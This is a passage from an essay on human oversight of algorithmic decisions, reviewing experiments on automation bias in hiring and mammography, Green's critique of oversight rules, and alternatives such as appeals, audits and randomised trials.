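Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice far more closely. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online panel. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

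Participants received no advice on the first vacancy. For the others, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had set the bias. In the "realistic" condition, the researchers copied the average preferences of three language models they had tested on résumés. In the "extreme" condition, the AI recommended every white candidate for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager, and none for low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper. The researchers also tested both patterns in reverse.

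| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI favours white candidates | Well-paid jobs: participants do | Badly paid jobs: AI favours white candidates | Badly paid jobs: participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Realistic bias | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Realistic bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Extreme bias | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
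| Extreme bias, reversed | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's when the bias was realistic, and differed slightly when the bias was extreme. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, the extreme reversed bias lowered the chance of a mostly white shortlist for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points.

Carelessness cannot explain all of this, because the researchers had excluded the 345 of 2,300 trials in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. But the design made the advice easy to follow, because the other four candidates were about equally good. Their résumés gave participants no reason to reject the advice, and using it to break a tie was not a mistake in any single case. The discrimination is visible only across many choices. Such close matches are fairly realistic, since the last few candidates for a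 real job are often hard to tell apart.

The 55 per cent in the European experiment and the 90 per cent in the American one measure different things, so they do not show that Americans are more obedient. The European professionals chose between applicants who visibly differed, and had money at stake in the result. Most of the Americans had little or no experience of hiring.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

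In medicine, researchers can often check a reviewer's answer against the truth. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each of 50 breast X-rays looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each X-ray. It was right for the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

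The first two columns of figures in the table are the study's results. The other two apply those results to the 40 images, 28 of which came with a correct suggestion.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Wrong suggestions fixed, out of 12 | Right suggestions spoiled, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
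| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Anyone who accepted every AI suggestion would have made 12 errors. The inexperienced radiologists made about 15, and the very experienced ones made between 11 and 12. Only the very experienced radiologists met the condition that a reviewer must fix more errors than they create, and they barely did so, even though the AI's 30 per cent error rate left them plenty to fix.

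These figures overstate the effect of AI on accuracy because Dratsch and colleagues compared doctors' accuracy after right suggestions with their accuracy after wrong ones, rather than with unaided reading. Part of the gap therefore comes from the help that right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the study measured how doctors respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool that hospitals use.

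In a later study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, 10 readers examined mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Among cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images when readers used the AI, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47.

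### Where reviewers did better

When the AI's error was a false alarm on a healthy breast, the same readers did better with its help, correctly clearing 39 per cent of cases compared with 21 per cent alone. The suspicion score that the tool attached to each prompt may explain this unexpected improvement. In one example the highest score was only 35 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about a patch that they would otherwise have marked.

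False alarms are also easier to check than omissions. When the AI marks a spot, the reader can look at it, but when it misses a cancer, there is no mark to examine. Similarly, a recruiter can ask about a gap between jobs if the retailer's software flags it, but if the software misses that the applicant studied for an accounting exam at night, nothing on the screen will prompt the recruiter to ask.

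Expertise also helped. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable 63 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 23 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's mark. Very experienced readers did so 63 per cent of the time in both cases. With 30 ratings in each group, the result is suggestive at best, and it shows experts resisting the AI's errors, not improving with its help.

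The most encouraging case outside medicine is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The staff probably had an advantage over the European professionals because they also knew what the caller had reported.

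Recent experiments in which reviewers clearly improved a system's decisions overall are hard to find. The reviewers who did relatively well had long experience, separate information or a specific claim to check. The retailer's recruiter, who has a score and a few seconds to review it, may have long experience but has neither of the other two advantages.

### Two biases that need opposite remedies

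In automation bias, a reviewer defers to the machine regardless of what they would have concluded alone. It takes two forms. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a radiologist overlooks a cancer that the AI missed. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's own views and discounting the rest. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on selective adherence among public officials, and Selten and colleagues, who found that police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition. A score of 31 will seem convincing if the recruiter already distrusts people who leave jobs early, but it may not if the recruiter went to the same school as the applicant.

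The usual remedies for automation bias strengthen the reviewer's own judgement. The retailer could hide the score until the recruiter has formed an opinion, allow more time or encourage overrides. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports Dratsch's view that reviewers also defer less when they feel accountable for their decisions. But a prejudiced recruiter's initial opinion will reflect that prejudice, and these remedies will make the recruiter feel entitled to act on it.

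Selective adherence calls for checks on the reviewer. The retailer could require reasons for every override, compare overrides by applicants' sex and nationality, or have a second recruiter decide disputed cases. These measures make disagreeing with the software more work, so a recruiter who already defers to it will defer even more. An organisation therefore needs to know which bias its recruiters have before it chooses a remedy. It could find out by asking them to rate some invented applicants, and later to rate the same applicants again with randomly assigned scores shown. Recruiters with automation bias would raise or lower their ratings towards the score, while selective ones would do so only when the score fitted their preconceptions.

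The three experiments do not fit neatly under either heading. The radiologists seem to have deferred. Gaudeul and colleagues say that their professionals were averse to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias, and overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But the professionals' stated preferences predicted their choices about equally well with and without AI. Someone who always prefers Germans will appear to follow an AI that prefers Germans, even if they never look at its recommendation.

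In the American experiment, people who called the advice unimportant hardly changed their choices when an extreme bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but their choices shifted by 49 percentage points when the bias contradicted those stereotypes. The opposite would be expected if they followed advice more readily when it confirmed stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a familiar bias because they recognise it more easily.

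Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act mentions, and that the Act requires the company that provides the system to make overseers aware of it. But its causes include workload and organisation, which the company that uses the system controls. They also doubt that a regulator could prove the bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. Awareness may not help much either, since the European professionals were explicitly warned about the generic AI and still followed that AI as often as the fair one.

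### Green's case against oversight rules

Such findings led the researcher Ben Green to conclude that governments should stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 require human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

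Green argues that policies requiring human oversight all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that there is little evidence they can. He cites London police officers who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk scores, they frequently do so to detain defendants whose scores favoured release, and they are often harsher towards black defendants than white ones with the same score.

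He then argues that oversight rules do harm even when the overseer does nothing, because they make a bad system look acceptable. Two American state supreme courts allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing on the grounds that the judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County defended its algorithm by pointing out that its staff were willing to use their own judgement. Courts and officials relied on human discretion to justify the tools in these examples, but we can't tell whether they would have rejected the tools without it, since a government that wants to save money may find another justification.

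Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The agency could not start using it until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. If a system violates fundamental rights, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight.

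The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want the software, which is reasonable because they have the data and the money. The proposal would also have exposed the results of Robodebt's pilot. Public approval is a weaker safeguard. The Dutch government's harsh approach to benefit fraud had support in parliament, and voters might well have approved a model presented as a way to catch cheats. A scheme for government agencies also would not cover the retailer.

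### The case for keeping a person

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) accept that reviewers may trust a system too much or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, but still defend oversight because they think an extra safeguard is better than none. They add that oversight keeps somebody responsible, since a court cannot hold software liable, and leaves room for empathy. Their example is a teacher who finds out that a failing pupil has a learning disability or looks after siblings at home, and gives the pupil more time.

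The teacher's example supports human involvement, but not the kind that most reviewers provide. The teacher knows the pupil and can ask questions, whereas the recruiter has four hundred files and no one to call. Human review can also do harm, as it did when the inexperienced radiologists introduced more errors into the machine's suggestions than they corrected.

Defenders of human review argue more convincingly that someone must watch the software to be able to stop it if it starts rejecting everyone over fifty. Although their participants copied the AI closely, Wilson and colleagues oppose removing people from hiring, because people are flexible and can be held to account. Green also opposes leaving decisions to software alone. However, an analyst who compares monthly rejection rates could stop a faulty system without a person having to approve each decision.

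The remaining dispute is mostly about whether an organisation must show that its reviewers help before it starts using a system, or may correct problems with their review afterwards. Levitina wants continuous assessment of whether human control works, which an organisation could combine with Green's advance test. The EDPS now calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that definition, an organisation cannot claim effective oversight without evidence of results, however well it has trained its staff.

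### The person who takes the blame

Holding a person responsible is fair only if that person has some control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a light on the control panel misled operators into thinking that a valve had closed.

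Green similarly argues that, in government, oversight rules let vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto low-ranking staff. Suppose a newspaper discovers that the retailer's software marks down older applicants. The retailer can truthfully say that a trained recruiter approved every rejection. This would direct attention to someone who didn't choose the software, couldn't see how it worked and had a few seconds for each file.

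This also complicates Dratsch's advice to make reviewers feel accountable. Accountability may make radiologists look harder, and they have the image and the training to form an independent view. But a recruiter who sees only a number has little else to examine, and may always agree with the software to protect themselves, since a mistake is easier to defend if the system made it too. There is some evidence that people feel less responsible when they defer to an algorithm, so reviewers may be blamed for decisions that they don't feel are their own. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh in which people did not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they felt they were obeying an authority.

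The reviewer's job can itself make mistakes more likely. Psychologists have known since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within half an hour. Green cites older research which found that automating part of a task can make the rest harder for people and let their skills decline. In Inside Precision Medicine, Dratsch cites the repetitiveness of breast screening as a reason to worry about automation bias.

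Direct studies of people who approve automated decisions all day are harder to find, so it is uncertain how quickly a recruiter's attention would fade or how the job would affect their health. But the recruiter might feel like a tool if the retailer employs them to click a button mainly so that it can tell a regulator a human was involved, and has no interest in their judgement. The retailer would then be treating an employee as an object because of a rule meant to stop it from treating applicants that way.

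### What could replace the individual reviewer

Improving the software is the most direct alternative, and it works best where automation bias is strong. In the American experiment, people given balanced recommendations chose balanced shortlists, so correcting the AI would also have corrected their choices. Improving the software works less well where reviewers follow their own preferences, as the German professionals did on nationality. Removing a characteristic can also make predictions less accurate, as it did for the fair AI, and an employer that cares only about performance will be reluctant to accept the loss.

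Reviewers can fix more errors than they create if they review only appealed decisions. The reviewer who overrode 40 per cent of wrong decisions and 5 per cent of right ones created more errors than they fixed, because so few of the software's decisions were wrong. Suppose that people appeal mostly when they have good reason to, so that 30 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong. The same reviewer would then fix 12 errors in every hundred appeals and create three or four. The applicant also brings new information, which the participants in the European experiment did not have.

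The benefit disappears if people appeal correct decisions as readily as wrong ones. Green, like Orwat, doubts that many people will manage to appeal, and adds that the harm has already occurred by the time they do. A retailer could partly address this objection by inviting every rejected applicant to respond before the rejection becomes final.

Audits can reveal bias that no individual reviewer or applicant could see. In the American experiment, each shortlist was defensible, and the preference for one race showed only in the totals. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend auditing the final decisions that people make with the software, because a fair AI can still lead to unfair hiring. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also suggests showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases. But someone must have access and a reason to carry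 out an audit. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, point out that few laws require audits of hiring systems, even though some of the models they tested discriminated significantly, especially against black men.

Banning an AI tool makes sense when people decide at least as well without it. The American participants treated white and non-white candidates equally when they had no AI, so banning a biased tool would have made their shortlists fairer. In the European experiment, a ban would hardly have worsened employers' choices, because the professionals chose no better with the AI than without it. But if American judges detain too many people even when a score recommends release, taking away the score might make things worse.

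### A trial that could decide between them

All of these comparisons rest on experiments that lasted minutes or a few sessions. A large employer or benefits office could instead assign cases at random to five procedures and run them for a year:

- staff decide without software
- software decides alone
- software recommends and a person approves each decision
- software decides and anyone may respond before the decision is final
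- software decides and auditors correct it every month

The trial would have to count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. An employer could hire a small random sample of the applicants it would have rejected and see how they perform. This costs money but harms no applicant, although a court could not experiment as freely with defendants who might be dangerous. Reviewers would need their normal workload, because those who know researchers are watching may read the first hundred files unusually well.

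Such a trial would need about 6,700 cases with known outcomes under each procedure to detect a fall in errors from 5 to 4 per cent with the usual statistical confidence. Four hundred applicants for one vacancy would be far too few, and detecting a difference among older or foreign applicants would require an even larger trial.

If having a person approve the software's decisions did not reduce serious errors compared with the software alone, the organisation should move its reviewers to appeals or audits, provided that those did better. If approval helped only when experienced staff did it, the organisation should stop giving the job to beginners. If staff without software did best, there would be a good case for withdrawing the software. Few organisations have a reason to make these comparisons, because most oversight laws require only that a suitable person be in place. An agency that had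 to win approval under Green's scheme would have a reason to make them.
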